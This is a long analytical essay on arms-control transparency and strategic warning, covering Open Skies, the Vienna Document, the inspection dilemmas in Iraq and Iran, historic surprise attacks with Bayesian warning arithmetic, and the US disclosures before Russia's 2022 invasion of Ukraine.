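NATO members and former members of the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Open Skies in March 1992, and it took effect in 2002. Each state had to accept a yearly quota of flights, loosely based on its size, and could make no more flights than it accepted. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance*, the United States had a quota of 42, as did Russia and Belarus together, while Portugal had two. No state could use more than half of another's quota.

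The observing state gave at least 72 hours' notice before its team arrived and handed over a flight plan at least 24 hours before take-off. The host could ask for changes on grounds of safety or logistics, but it could not put any territory off limits. Officials from both states were on board and processed the images together. The host kept a copy, and any other member could buy one. A government could therefore show an Open Skies photograph to its allies or its public without exposing a secret source, which Eisenhower could not do with his U-2 pictures.

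The negotiators limited the cameras to a resolution of 30 centimetres and the radar to three metres. Spitzer explains that they wanted observers to recognise a tank but not study its antenna. The notice period was another limit because, as the Congressional Research Service (2019) pointed out, it gave the host time to suspend sensitive exercises. The flights were better suited to watching things that nobody can move in a day, such as airfields, barracks and missile sites.

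Open Skies members made more than 1,500 flights between 2002 and 2019. In 2017 Russia used its whole quota, flying over 28 NATO states, while the United States flew 16 times over Russia and Belarus. Both had satellites that could photograph more than the planes could. The images from the flights mattered more to countries without their own satellites, such as Finland, Poland and the Baltic states. This fits Lindley's finding that monitors help most where there are few competing sources of information.

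Between April and July 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, Western states made about twenty flights over the Russian side of the Ukrainian border. Russia allowed the flights while it was supporting the revolt across that border. They did not stop the war, and the unarmed planes could not enter the war zone.

The treaty broke down gradually. Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed enclave between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres, which the United States considered a violation. The Moscow Times (2020) reported in May that the United States had accused Russia of having "weaponized the treaty". The United States left in November 2020. Russia left in December 2021, when its troops were already gathering near Ukraine. But it had announced its departure that January, before the build-up began, so the withdrawal is poor evidence that it was preparing to attack.

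### Russia and the Vienna Document

A separate agreement, the Vienna Document, covers military exercises. Under it, members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), including Russia, Ukraine and the United States, exchange information about their forces and budgets every year and admit some inspectors. According to the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012), a government must announce any activity involving at least 9,000 troops and let others observe any involving at least 13,000. The announcement is normally due 42 days ahead.

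As an exception, a government may wait until an exercise begins to announce it if its own troops had no advance warning. Russia held many such exercises. PIR Center (2022), a Russian research institute, acknowledged that Russia could ease some Western concerns by being more open about them.

Under the Vienna Document, a state worried by a neighbour's unusual military activity can demand an explanation, which is due within 48 hours, and can then call a meeting. Ukraine demanded an explanation from Russia on 11 February 2022. Russia's delegation called the request groundless, saying the troops were on "routine and scheduled military exercises", according to TASS's *Ukraine's request for consultations under Vienna Document groundless*. Russia stayed away from the meeting on 15 February and invaded Ukraine nine days later.

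The refusal was alarming, but it gave Ukraine little new information about whether Russia would attack. The Kyiv Post's *Ukraine calls for urgent OSCE meeting after Russia ignores Kyiv request* (2022) notes that Russia had also failed to explain its troop movements in 2014, when it attacked. In April 2021 Russia again refused to explain a build-up, but it did not invade.

Even when a state answered questions about its military activity, the answer could be unhelpful. Belarus replied to the Baltic states' questions about its joint exercise with Russia, but the Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence (2022) found the reply incomplete. Lithuania still thanked Belarus for its willingness to talk, in a statement to the OSCE (2022). Russian forces then attacked Kyiv from Belarus.

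### Whether openness improves relations or follows from them

The history of Open Skies suggests that openness mostly follows from good relations. The Soviet Union refused the flights at the height of the Cold War and accepted them as the conflict ended. Russia and the United States gave them up when relations worsened. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, draws on the strategist Colin Gray to argue that hostile states will not limit the forces they need for their political goals. If Gray is right, states can agree to inspection only when their relations are good enough that they have little need for it.

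However, Hungary and Romania opened their skies while they still distrusted each other and stopped once they were allies, so good relations cannot fully explain openness. An article on War on the Rocks, a military affairs site, argues that states can reach arms control agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones. Openness and better relations may also share a cause. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), political upheaval inside a country, such as a change of leader, can make an agreement possible. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 could explain both why the Soviet Union began to accept inspectors and why the Cold War ended.

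To test whether openness itself affects relations between states, researchers need cases in which it changed for reasons unrelated to those relations. The Open Skies Treaty provided one in 2018. Georgia rejected any allocation of that year's flight quotas that let Russia fly over it, and because the members had to agree unanimously, they made no regular flights that year. Finland, for example, lost its flights over Russia because of a dispute between Russia and Georgia. If the flights had been reducing tension, relations with Russia should have worsened more for countries without their own satellites, such as Finland, than for countries that had them. But militarized disputes are too rare for one year to show much, and many Western governments also expelled Russian diplomats in 2018 over a poisoning in England.

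Archives may be more useful. If openness changes decisions, they should contain records of leaders cancelling a mobilisation or cutting a weapons order because of what inspectors found. If openness only follows from good relations, the records should show that leaders made such decisions before the first inspectors arrived.

### Why a deal that would help both sides can fail

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that hostile states seldom let each other inspect because inspectors who can find hidden weapons can also find out how to win a war. Weapons are expensive, so two rivals that both limited them could keep the same balance of power and save money. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat, but Coe and Vaynman say a state can remove this fear by letting inspectors look wherever they like.

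Suppose states A and B again dispute a prize worth 100, and B could secretly build a new weapon. Under a deal, B gives up the weapon and receives 45, while A receives 55. Cheating would be worth 65 to B if A missed it, but only 25 if A caught it. B will therefore comply only if A would catch it cheating at least half the time. In general, if complying is worth c to B, undetected cheating is worth u and detected cheating is worth v, B will comply only if the chance of detection is at least (u − c)/(u − v).

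If A's satellites would catch B cheating only 30% of the time, B must admit inspectors to make the deal work. But the inspectors will also see B's bunkers and air defences. Suppose A's expected payoff from attacking B is 45 before the inspections, less than the deal gives it. If the inspections raise that payoff to 50, A still prefers the deal. If they raise it to 60, A would do better to attack, so B keeps the inspectors out.

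B could offer A a larger share to make up for this, but that would make cheating more tempting for B. If A received 60 and B 40, A would need to catch cheating 62.5% of the time. That would take even more inspection, which would reveal more targets.

Coe and Vaynman's formal model is more complicated, because the two states bargain repeatedly and B's attempts to arm may fail. It also treats an attack, sanctions and an arms build-up by A as versions of the same costly response. The model implies that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, a deal would always be possible, however quickly B could arm, because B could keep increasing its transparency until A was sure to catch any cheating.

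The theory predicts that a deal needs no inspectors when a state's own satellites and spies can check compliance, as with the SALT agreements, which relied on national technical means. When inspectors are necessary, it predicts that states will agree to admit them if the inspectors would see few other secrets, and that there will be no deal if they would see too many.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which were too big to hide and took years to build, but not armies or air forces. Limits on those would have required inspections, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how small its stocks of war material were. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows how negotiators can reduce the risk that inspections will expose secrets. The missiles it banned were on mobile launchers that satellites could lose track of. American officials first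 proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own factories. They later devised a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving a plant without revealing the details of permitted ones.

These cases fit the theory well, but much of the evidence is officials' own claims that inspections would be dangerous, and officials may say this because they dislike a deal for other reasons. Soviet leaders came to suspect that their own generals were objecting to inspections to hide waste and incompetence. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they study account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries, but the share that safer inspections could have prevented may be much smaller.

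### Inspectors in Saddam Hussein's palaces

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and sent inspectors to check. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the war, and for years afterwards it hid parts of that programme and most of its biological one. By 1996 it had suspended the programmes, but it still obstructed the inspectors and planned to restart the programmes when sanctions ended.

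Coe and Vaynman, drawing heavily on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam obstructed inspections to protect himself. The United States was trying to have him overthrown. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. The office responsible for hiding Iraq's weapons was also responsible for Saddam's safety, so inspectors who questioned its staff about weapons would also learn about his security. His palaces were big enough to conceal weapons work, but he also lived in them. Almost all the obstruction happened at such places, and in captured recordings Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

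Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had weapons. Some intelligence analysts suggested that Saddam feared for his safety, but by 2002 the official view was that Iraq's programmes continued, despite little direct evidence.

This is good evidence that using an inspection to spy can ruin it. Coe and Vaynman go further and say that the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off. That is doubtful, because the United States wanted Saddam gone as well as disarmed. In 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, suggested that sanctions might stay even if he complied, which gave him little reason to take the risk. Inspectors returned in November 2002 with much better access, including to palaces, and found no stockpiles, but the United States still invaded in March 2003.

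### Iran's bombed nuclear sites

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and other powers to limit its nuclear programme. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) closely monitored Iran's reactors and enrichment plants but did not get similar access to its military bases. Critics called this a loophole, but Coe and Vaynman defended it, arguing that free access to the bases could have given the United States targets for a future war and that Iran would probably have refused a deal that required such access.

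In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordo and Isfahan that IAEA inspectors had been visiting. Iran could reasonably conclude that inspection had not protected it. However, the attackers did not need inspectors to find these sites. An Iranian opposition group had exposed Natanz in 2002, and the American, British and French leaders had revealed Fordo in 2009. Inspection reports may have helped with details, such as how much uranium each site held, but the bombing supports Coe and Vaynman's argument much less than the CIA's conduct in Iraq does.

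The attack also stopped an inspection of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran had declared the plant on 12 June, and inspectors were due there the next day, when Israel struck. According to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location in November 2026.

By then inspectors had been shut out of Iran's main sites for more than sixteen months, and a second war with Israel and the United States had begun on 28 February 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September, the same month the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council. They could not account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for up to ten weapons if enriched further. Libnanews points out that losing track of the uranium does not prove that Iran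 has diverted it.

On 15 November Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said that inspectors would not return to the damaged sites until Iran's conditions were met and the war was definitively over. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that he also suspected the agency of wanting to learn how well American weapons had worked. This may have been an excuse, but the worry is reasonable, because an inspector's report that a buried hall survived would show the attackers where to aim next. Coe and Vaynman suggest using a neutral monitor that reveals only whether a state is complying, but this helps only if the state trusts the monitor to keep everything else secret.

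Supporters of the 2015 deal can reply that monitoring delayed the conflict. Israel had openly considered bombing Iran's nuclear sites before the deal, but did not do so while inspectors were confirming that Iran kept to the limits. The United States abandoned the deal in 2018, Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and restricted the inspectors from 2021, and Israel bombed the sites in 2025. This sequence is consistent with the supporters' argument, but the limits may have mattered more than the monitoring. The deal allowed Iran to enrich uranium only to 3.67%, which made an attack less urgent. Israel also had a better opportunity in 2025, after it had badly weakened Iran's ally Hezbollah in Lebanon.

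## Surprise attacks that succeeded despite warning

The victims of several famous surprise attacks had received intelligence that an attack might be coming, in time to act on it. In *Surprise Attack*, Betts (1982) studied cases from the mid-twentieth century and concluded that the attacks succeeded because political leaders did not believe the warnings, not because intelligence services failed to give them. If he is right, collecting more information through satellites and inspections will do little to prevent surprise. But disbelieving a warning can be reasonable, because most warnings of war turn out to be false.

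### True clues among false ones at Pearl Harbor

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962), on the Japanese attack of December 1941, is the classic study of surprise attack despite warning. According to Stanford University Press's page for the book, Washington could usually predict Japan's diplomatic moves and military deployments. But the clues to this attack were scattered among several agencies, and other evidence pointed to an advance into Siberia or southward. Wohlstetter called the true clues signals and the misleading ones noise. The signals look obvious now because we know what followed. Some of the noise was accurate, since Japan also advanced south, invading Malaya the same day.

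*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) describes how US forces misread or failed to share warnings before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941. On 27 November the US Navy warned its commanders of a possible "sudden aggressive move in any direction", but naval analysts in Hawaii expected Japan to attack Malaya. The Navy did not tell Army intelligence in Hawaii that Japanese diplomats were burning their codes. At 7.02 on the morning of the attack, radar operators reported approaching aircraft, and the duty officer assumed they were American bombers arriving from the mainland.

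Japan's aircraft carriers had also stopped sending radio messages. Edward Layton, the Pacific Fleet's intelligence officer, took this to mean that they were still in home waters. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, an article on when an analyst should raise the alarm, uses a model to show that the silence carried considerable information. The value of such a clue depends on how often it appears when no attack is coming, and carriers also fall silent in harbour.

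The Japanese fleet sent to attack Pearl Harbor had orders to turn back if the Americans discovered it early enough, so American commanders might have prevented the raid if they had believed a warning. War would still have been very likely, because Japan was about to invade the Philippines as well as Malaya.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that a hostile neighbour attacks in 2% of the months when relations are tense. It moves tanks to the border before 80% of its attacks, but it also moves them in 10% of the months without an attack, for exercises or to make a threat. In 1,000 tense months there will be 20 attacks, and tanks will move before 16 of them. Tanks will also move in 98 of the 980 peaceful months. An analyst who sees them moving should therefore put the chance of an attack at 16 in 114, or about 14%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light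 of new evidence, gives the same answer:

(0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 0.14

An attack is now seven times as likely as it was before the tanks moved, but it is still improbable, and an analyst who reports this is correct. Another clue of the same quality would raise the chance to about 57%, but only if it is independent of the tanks. A call-up of reservists for the same exercise adds little, because the exercise explains both. An attacker can also make tank movements less informative by holding frequent exercises beforehand. If tanks move in 40% of peaceful months, the same movement implies only a 4% chance of attack.

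Even at a 14% probability of attack, mobilising is worthwhile if the harm it would prevent in an attack is more than about seven times the harm it causes. The harm from mobilising includes the risk of provoking a war as well as the expense. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the binary*, notes that Israeli leaders hesitated in 1973 because mobilising would hurt the economy and might encourage Egypt and Syria to prepare for war. In the example, a government that mobilised at every alarm would do so needlessly 98 times. If one in ten of those mobilisations frightened the neighbour into a war, mobilising would cause about ten wars, half as many as the neighbour would have started anyway.

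### Stalin's fear of provoking Hitler

By June 1941 Germany had massed about three million men near the Soviet border, and its reconnaissance aircraft had been flying over Soviet territory for months. Churchill had warned Stalin in April. Richard Sorge, a Soviet spy with friends in the German embassy in Tokyo, also reported that an attack was coming. In mid-June an agent in the German air ministry reported that preparations were complete and Germany could strike at any time. Stalin wrote an obscene note on that report, calling the agent a spreader of disinformation.

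Stalin had reasons to doubt the warnings of a German invasion. Britain was fighting Germany almost alone and would have welcomed a war between Germany and the Soviet Union, which gave him cause to distrust Churchill's warning. The Germans spread stories that their troops near the Soviet border were preparing to invade Britain or were there to support new demands, and Stalin expected an ultimatum before any attack. Hitler had also postponed the invasion from May, which made agents who had reported the earlier date look unreliable.

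Betts emphasises another motive, Stalin's belief that he could avert the attack by avoiding "provocative" defensive measures. Stalin resisted his generals' requests to put the border armies on full alert. The alert order went out only a few hours before the invasion and still told troops not to respond to provocations. Many units did not receive it in time. By the Soviet count, the air force lost about 1,200 aircraft on the first day, most of them on the ground.

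If Stalin had believed the warnings, many of those aircraft would have been saved, but Germany would probably still have invaded. Hitler had ordered preparations in December 1940, and he thought too little of the Soviet army to be deterred by an alert. Stalin's caution could have helped prevent war only if Hitler had still been undecided.

### Israel and "the conception"

In October 1973, Israeli intelligence had abundant evidence that Egypt and Syria were about to attack, but explained it away. The Agranat Commission (1974), Israel's official inquiry into the war, found that military intelligence had clung to an assumption, known as "the conception", that Egypt would not attack until it had enough air power to cripple Israel's airfields, and that Syria would not launch a full attack without Egypt. The assumption about Egypt became obsolete once President Anwar Sadat settled for a more limited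 attack, in which his army would cross the Suez Canal under the protection of anti-aircraft missiles.

Earlier alarms had not been followed by attacks. Israel State Archives' *December 1972* describes a meeting that Prime Minister Golda Meir called on 1 December 1972, after reports that Egypt might renew the fighting. In spring 1973, further reports pointed to an attack in mid-May. The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, prepared the army for war, although Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, doubted that Egypt would attack. No attack came, which strengthened Zeira's reputation. Historians disagree about whether Sadat had postponed a real attack or never intended one.

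Egypt had meanwhile made its preparations look routine. As Copple explains, the army held yearly exercises near the canal so that Israeli analysts would get used to seeing troops there. About a week before the war, Egypt called up reservists for the latest exercise, then announced that it had released 20,000 of them. As in the worked example, this spoiled the clue, because the same movements were now almost as consistent with peace as with war.

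Other warnings were harder to dismiss. King Hussein of Jordan met Meir secretly in late September, though Brookings' *Enigma* notes that people still dispute exactly what he told her. The Jerusalem Post's *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs from Arganot Commission* quotes an Israeli assessment of 2 October that opened with information that Syria planned a major attack to occupy the Golan Heights, but then argued that Syria was too weak to try it alone. On 5 October Soviet transport planes began collecting Soviet families from Cairo and Damascus, as Kissinger told President Nixon the next day in *Arab-Israeli Fighting* (1973).

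By then five of the six senior Israeli analysts of Egypt and Syria thought war highly likely or certain, but Israel's leaders did not know this. Military intelligence was the only body that prepared estimates for them, and its summary still rated the probability of war as low, or even "lower than low".

That night the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, met Ashraf Marwan in London. Marwan was a son-in-law of the late President Nasser, had worked closely with Sadat and had been passing secrets to Israel for years. Israel State Archives' *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior* reproduces the message that followed, which gave the time of a joint attack as towards evening on Saturday 6 October. At about 4.30 a.m. Zeira told the army to expect war at 18.00, but it began at about 14.00.

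Zeira later argued that Marwan was a double agent. Marwan's good record cannot rule this out, because a government may save its means of deception until the stakes are high, as Axelrod argues in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*. But a double agent would have served Egypt better by saying nothing that night, since Marwan's warning led Israel to start mobilising several hours before the attack.

Meir approved the large mobilisation Elazar wanted, but rejected his proposal to bomb Syria first. The minutes in Ynet's *Morning of Yom Kippur War* record her fear that the world would see Israel as the aggressor. She also expected to need American aid, according to Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out*.

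The army's plans made Israel especially vulnerable to a late warning. Zeira had promised enough notice for an orderly call-up of the reserves, but the Agranat Commission found no grounds for such a promise. It also found that the army had no detailed plan for its regular troops to hold both fronts alone. INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* credits Elazar with putting those troops on high alert on 5 October despite the low estimate of the likelihood of war, but concludes that he and Dayan underrated the risk that the troops would struggle until the reserves arrived. The commission thought Elazar should have recommended a partial mobilisation at the start of that week and an extensive one by 5 October, even without knowing what Egypt intended. The worked example supports this criticism, because the decision depended on the consequences of being wrong as well as on the likelihood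 of war.

### Whether belief would have kept the peace in 1973

An earlier mobilisation would almost certainly have helped the Israeli army hold the canal and the Golan. It is less clear whether it would have prevented the attack, because Sadat might have postponed the war but would still have wanted the Sinai back.

Israel tried to prevent the war through diplomacy. According to *From Low Probability to Yom Kippur War* (2014), on the eve of the war it asked Kissinger to tell Egypt, Syria and the Soviet Union that Israel did not intend to attack, but would respond with all its strength if attacked. This message could reassure an enemy who feared an Israeli attack, but Sadat was trying to recover lost territory. It also came too late to show what it would have achieved with a mobilised army behind it.

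Kipnis (2023) places the missed opportunity much earlier. At the beginning of 1973, Israel could either accept Kissinger's proposal for secret peace talks with Egypt or wait for Egypt to start a war. On this account, better warning could have improved the defence, but only a settlement could have removed the reason for the attack. Israel returned the Sinai under the peace treaty of 1979, so a settlement was possible, though it may have taken the war to persuade both governments to accept one.

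### Kuwait in 1990

In July 1990 Saddam Hussein accused Kuwait of stealing Iraqi oil and driving down its price, and sent about 100,000 troops to the border, where American satellites photographed them. On 25 July Charles Allen, the American intelligence officer responsible for warning, put the chance of an attack at about 60%, and on 1 August he warned that one was imminent. Arab leaders, including President Mubarak of Egypt, had assured Washington that Saddam would not invade, and many officials thought he was trying to frighten Kuwait into paying him. Iraqi troops invaded on 2 August.

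The photographs could not show whether Iraq meant to invade Kuwait or only to threaten it, because an army large enough to make a convincing threat is also large enough to invade a small country. Kuwait could not have stopped that army alone, so believing the warning would have mattered mainly if it had led the United States to commit before the attack to defending Kuwait.

It is uncertain whether an American commitment would have deterred Saddam. *The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered* (2023) draws on Iraqi records to argue that he acted less for Kuwait's oil wealth than because of how he saw the balance of power at the end of the Cold War. His government feared that the United States wanted to dominate the Gulf. American troops might have deterred him or confirmed that fear. In January 1991 he refused to leave Kuwait even with more than half a million American troops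 facing him, though giving up a conquest is politically harder than not attempting it.

### The attack that may not have happened in 1994

In October 1994 Saddam again moved troops towards Kuwait. This time the United States quickly sent aircraft and soldiers to the Gulf, and the Iraqi forces pulled back. *Defense Department Report, Thursday, October 20* (1994) reported that the United States was halting its deployment but would keep about 13,000 troops in Kuwait, and that Iraq must not send more forces south of the 32nd parallel.

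The contrast with 1990 is suggestive, because the leader and the border were the same and the American response was different. But Iraq was also much weaker after its defeat in 1991, and Saddam now knew that the United States would fight for Kuwait. He may never have planned to invade, and may have wanted to draw attention to the United Nations sanctions on Iraq. The Independent reported during the crisis that he was keeping the world guessing, and *Operation Vigilant Warrior*, an encyclopedia article on the American deployment, describes significant debate about his intentions.

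Israel and Syria had a similar scare while Kissinger was secretary of state. JTA's *U.S. Believes War Scare Is Over* reports that Israel told him it was about to call up some reservists but did not plan to attack. He obtained similar assurances from Syria and Egypt and passed them on. Promising not to attack when calling up reservists reduces the danger that the call-up itself will cause a war, though the calm that followed doesn't show whether it prevented one in this case.

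Grabo points out in *Warning Intelligence* that a successful warning may go unnoticed even inside the government, because analysts can rarely prove that it averted a disaster. Such successes can also make the warning system look worse than it is. In the worked example, 16 of the 114 alarms precede a planned attack. If mobilising persuades the neighbour to call off half of those attacks, only eight alarms end in war, and the system's apparent accuracy falls from 14% to 7%. Leaders who judge the system by that record will be less inclined to respond next time, although their earlier responses helped keep the peace.

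### Whether reform can cure surprise

In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, which preceded his book on surprise attack, Betts argued that no reorganisation can prevent intelligence failures, because the evidence is ambiguous and reforms decay. Remedies also have drawbacks. *Enemies of Intelligence*, a CIA review of his later book, gives an example. In 2005 an American commission recommended more centres to combine analysis from different agencies, and Betts objected that they would reduce competition between analysts and create large new bureaucracies.

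The political scientist Erik Dahl is more hopeful. He argues that most warnings before surprise attacks are too general to act on, but that precise ones can prevent attacks if leaders are receptive. The Israeli case supports him, because Marwan's message prompted the government to act within hours, when a week of troop movements had not. But Stalin rejected a report from his well-placed agent in the air ministry, which supports Betts.

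Israel tried to correct the faults of 1973 by giving its leaders more than one source of estimates and encouraging analysts to dissent. Copple argues that the same faults returned before October 2023, when Hamas, an armed group rather than a state, attacked from Gaza. Israeli officers had obtained Hamas's plan and dismissed it as "totally imaginative". This is evidence that reforms do not last, but it cannot show how many attacks the reforms helped prevent in the intervening fifty years.

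Ikani suggests that reformers should first find out whether the failure lay in the analysis, in getting the warning to leaders, or in how leaders responded. A new analytical unit might have helped Meir but would have done little for Stalin. Ikani also judges warnings separately from whether they prevent war, and counts the American warnings before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as a success even though Paris and Berlin doubted them.

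Copple recommends that armed forces plan to act on ambiguous warning instead of waiting for certainty. They could respond in small steps, such as cancelling leave and dispersing aircraft, which cost less than a general mobilisation and look less like preparations to attack. Keeping more troops permanently ready would also reduce the need for early warning, but it is expensive, and a neighbour could reasonably fear an attack at short notice.

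## American disclosures before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine

While Russia was preparing its February 2022 invasion of Ukraine, the American and British governments shared their warnings of an attack with newspapers and at press briefings, as well as with other officials. Israel in 1973 and the United States in 1990 had shared theirs mainly with officials. In 2022 the two governments hoped to dissuade Vladimir Putin from attacking. If that failed, they wanted to deny him an excuse and have Ukraine and its partners better prepared.

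### The scare of April 2021

In spring 2021 Russian troops gathered near Ukraine and in occupied Crimea, officially for exercises. According to a Guardian account reprinted in the Taipei Times in February 2026, American intelligence suggested that Putin might use a speech on 21 April to make the case for military action. A week before the speech, President Biden heard this and phoned Putin, asking him to pull back and offering him a summit, which the Americans knew he would like. The speech was milder than the Americans had expected, and the next day the Russian army announced that the exercises were over.

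The White House thought the offer had defused the crisis. It may have, but Putin may also have been testing reactions or waiting until he had a larger force. Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, had thought the troops in place that spring might be meant for a limited incursion.

The summit took place in Geneva in June. The Guardian reports that Putin hardly mentioned Ukraine there, and takes this as a sign that he had already given up on diplomacy, but *Out of the Shadows* (Jones 2026), a US Army War College monograph, describes a healthy discussion of Ukraine at the same meeting. Four weeks after the summit, Putin published a long essay arguing that Ukraine could be truly sovereign only in partnership with Russia.

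### From the Oval Office to the front page

Russian troops began to gather again in September, during a large annual exercise. In mid-October Biden's advisers showed him intercepted messages, agents' reports and satellite images that pointed to an invasion from several directions. The advisers expected Russian forces to seize Kyiv within days and kill President Volodymyr Zelenskyy. At the G20 summit in Rome in late October, Biden told the British, French, German and Italian leaders some of this, but only the British prime minister found it plausible.

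In early November Biden sent William Burns, the head of the CIA, to Moscow to tell Putin that Washington could see what he was preparing and that an invasion would have serious consequences for Russia. Putin was at his residence on the Black Sea and would speak only by telephone. He ignored the warning and complained about an American warship whose missiles, he said, could reach him in minutes. When Burns returned, he told Biden that Putin was going to invade.

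Haines briefed NATO in Brussels in mid-November and met considerable doubt. On 3 December the White House deliberately leaked an intelligence document to the *Washington Post*, containing satellite photographs and a warning that Russia was planning an offensive on several fronts early in 2022. Jones calls this the trial run for public disclosure. On 7 December, in a video call, Biden threatened Putin with severe sanctions and more weapons for Ukraine.

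In January the Americans began to publicize alleged Russian plots as well as troop numbers. On 14 January the Pentagon said that Russia had sent operatives to stage an attack on Russian speakers in eastern Ukraine and blame it on the Ukrainians. On 20 January Washington accused Russian intelligence of recruiting Ukrainian officials to run an occupied Ukraine, and named four of them. Britain then claimed that Moscow wanted to install Yevhen Murayev, a little-known former member of parliament, as prime minister, which many people found absurd. On 3 February American officials described a Russian plan for a fake video of a Ukrainian massacre, with corpses and actors playing mourners.

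Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told Americans on 11 February to leave Ukraine because Russia could invade any day. When Russia claimed to be sending troops home, American officials replied that about 7,000 more had arrived. On 18 February, six days before the invasion began, Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to attack.

### What the agencies released and what they kept

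A team of officials from several departments listed the secrets it wanted to use, and the intelligence agencies told it which ones they could release without exposing how they had obtained them. Haines told the Guardian that officials from different agencies could also comment on each item before it went out. Jones writes that, among other principles, the Biden administration required each release to serve a defined policy, add something not already public and be worth the risk to the source.

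The agencies withheld most of the raw intelligence and nearly all details of its sources. Two people told the Guardian that it probably came from intercepted communications of the Main Operations Directorate, the part of the Russian general staff that drafts war plans. If Washington had confirmed this, the directorate could have changed how it communicated.

Because of this secrecy, outsiders could check American claims about troop numbers but not about Russian plots. Anyone could buy satellite photographs of the Russian camps, and independent researchers used them to confirm much of what officials claimed. Hardly anyone disputed that the troops were there, but governments disagreed about what Putin meant to do with them, and the Americans could not show their best evidence of his intentions. Even allies did not always get much more information than the public. One European official recalled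 receiving classified briefings and reading the same information in the *New York Times* a few hours later.

### Why Kyiv, Paris and Berlin doubted the warnings

Sullivan thought the evidence was overwhelming and said that nothing the Americans had held back would have changed the doubters' minds. The doubters remembered the mistaken American intelligence about Iraq's weapons in 2003. In a heated conversation with the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, one European foreign minister recalled believing the Americans in 2003 and complained that they were again saying "you have to take our word for it".

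John Foreman, the British defence attaché in Moscow, met regularly with colleagues from other NATO countries but mostly failed to convince them that Russia would invade. He blamed the earlier intelligence failure over Iraq. That failure did not make the later intelligence wrong, but it gave allies good reason to ask for the sources.

The French and Germans also thought an invasion made no sense. A British defence intelligence official told the Guardian that the French and Germans began by asking why Putin would invade, while the British asked why he wouldn't. Étienne de Poncins, the French ambassador in Kyiv, said that his government had the same information about the troops but disagreed about "what was in Putin's head". Jervis described this pattern. Gustafson and colleagues fault French military intelligence for mirror-imaging, which means assuming that an adversary reasons as you do.

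Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, flew to Kyiv for talks on the evening before the invasion. He turned down a place in a midnight convoy of German diplomats, and Polish intelligence had to help him out of the country the next day.

Zelenskyy played the threat down for a different reason. He feared that talk of war would cause a panic that could wreck the economy and bring down the state before any invasion, and he suspected that this was Putin's real plan. In January he asked Biden to "calm down the messaging", told Ukrainians not to stock up on food and matches, and promised them barbecues as usual in the summer. Gustafson and colleagues cite estimates that the invasion scare cost Ukraine more than $15 billion. Zelenskyy also worried that a full mobilisation would let Putin claim that Ukraine was provoking a fight.

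Most of the evidence suggests that Zelenskyy did not expect an invasion, although a leader who privately expected one might have said the same things. In November he sent a senior security official to a European capital to say that the war scare was fake and that the Americans were using it to pressure Russia. In the second week of February, Ukrainian border guards intercepted a Chechen commander in Belarus reporting that his men would soon be in Kyiv. Zelenskyy learned of the recording but was still unconvinced. Since this was Ukraine's own evidence, American secrecy about sources cannot fully explain his disbelief.

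Several Ukrainians told the Guardian that Andriy Yermak, Zelenskyy's chief of staff, had persuaded the president that Russia would stick to methods it could deny. Yermak often spoke to Dmitry Kozak, Putin's deputy chief of staff. Putin had not told Kozak about the invasion plan, so any reassurance Kozak gave Yermak was probably sincere but would have been misleading.

The doubters also reinforced one another. Sceptics at Haines's briefing pointed out that even Ukraine was not convinced, while Zelenskyy was hearing from the French and Germans that the American warnings were nonsense. Each government could take the other's doubt as independent evidence, although both were largely relying on the same guess about what Putin would consider sensible.

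### What the disclosures achieved

The campaign did not deter Putin. It is less clear how much its organisers expected it to, though Sullivan said in February that "we are trying to stop a war". Teirilä (2024), in *Deterrence by Exposure?*, hypothesised that deterrence was the main aim but concluded that it came second to controlling the public story. Some of his evidence comes from interviews that American officials gave a year into the war, when they had reason to play down an aim they had missed. Teirilä also warns that knowing the outcome can change how people remember their decisions.

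Jones argues that the disclosures at least delayed the invasion, by spreading distrust in Moscow and forcing Russian officials to change their plans. American intercepts reportedly showed Russian officers worrying about how much Washington knew. But Jones relies on Western sources, which cannot establish why Russia attacked when it did. American officials had expected an attack around 20 January and then on 16 February, but neither attack came. Russia may have postponed the attack because of the publicity, or waited until its troops were ready or the Winter Olympics in Beijing had ended. The Americans may also have had the wrong dates.

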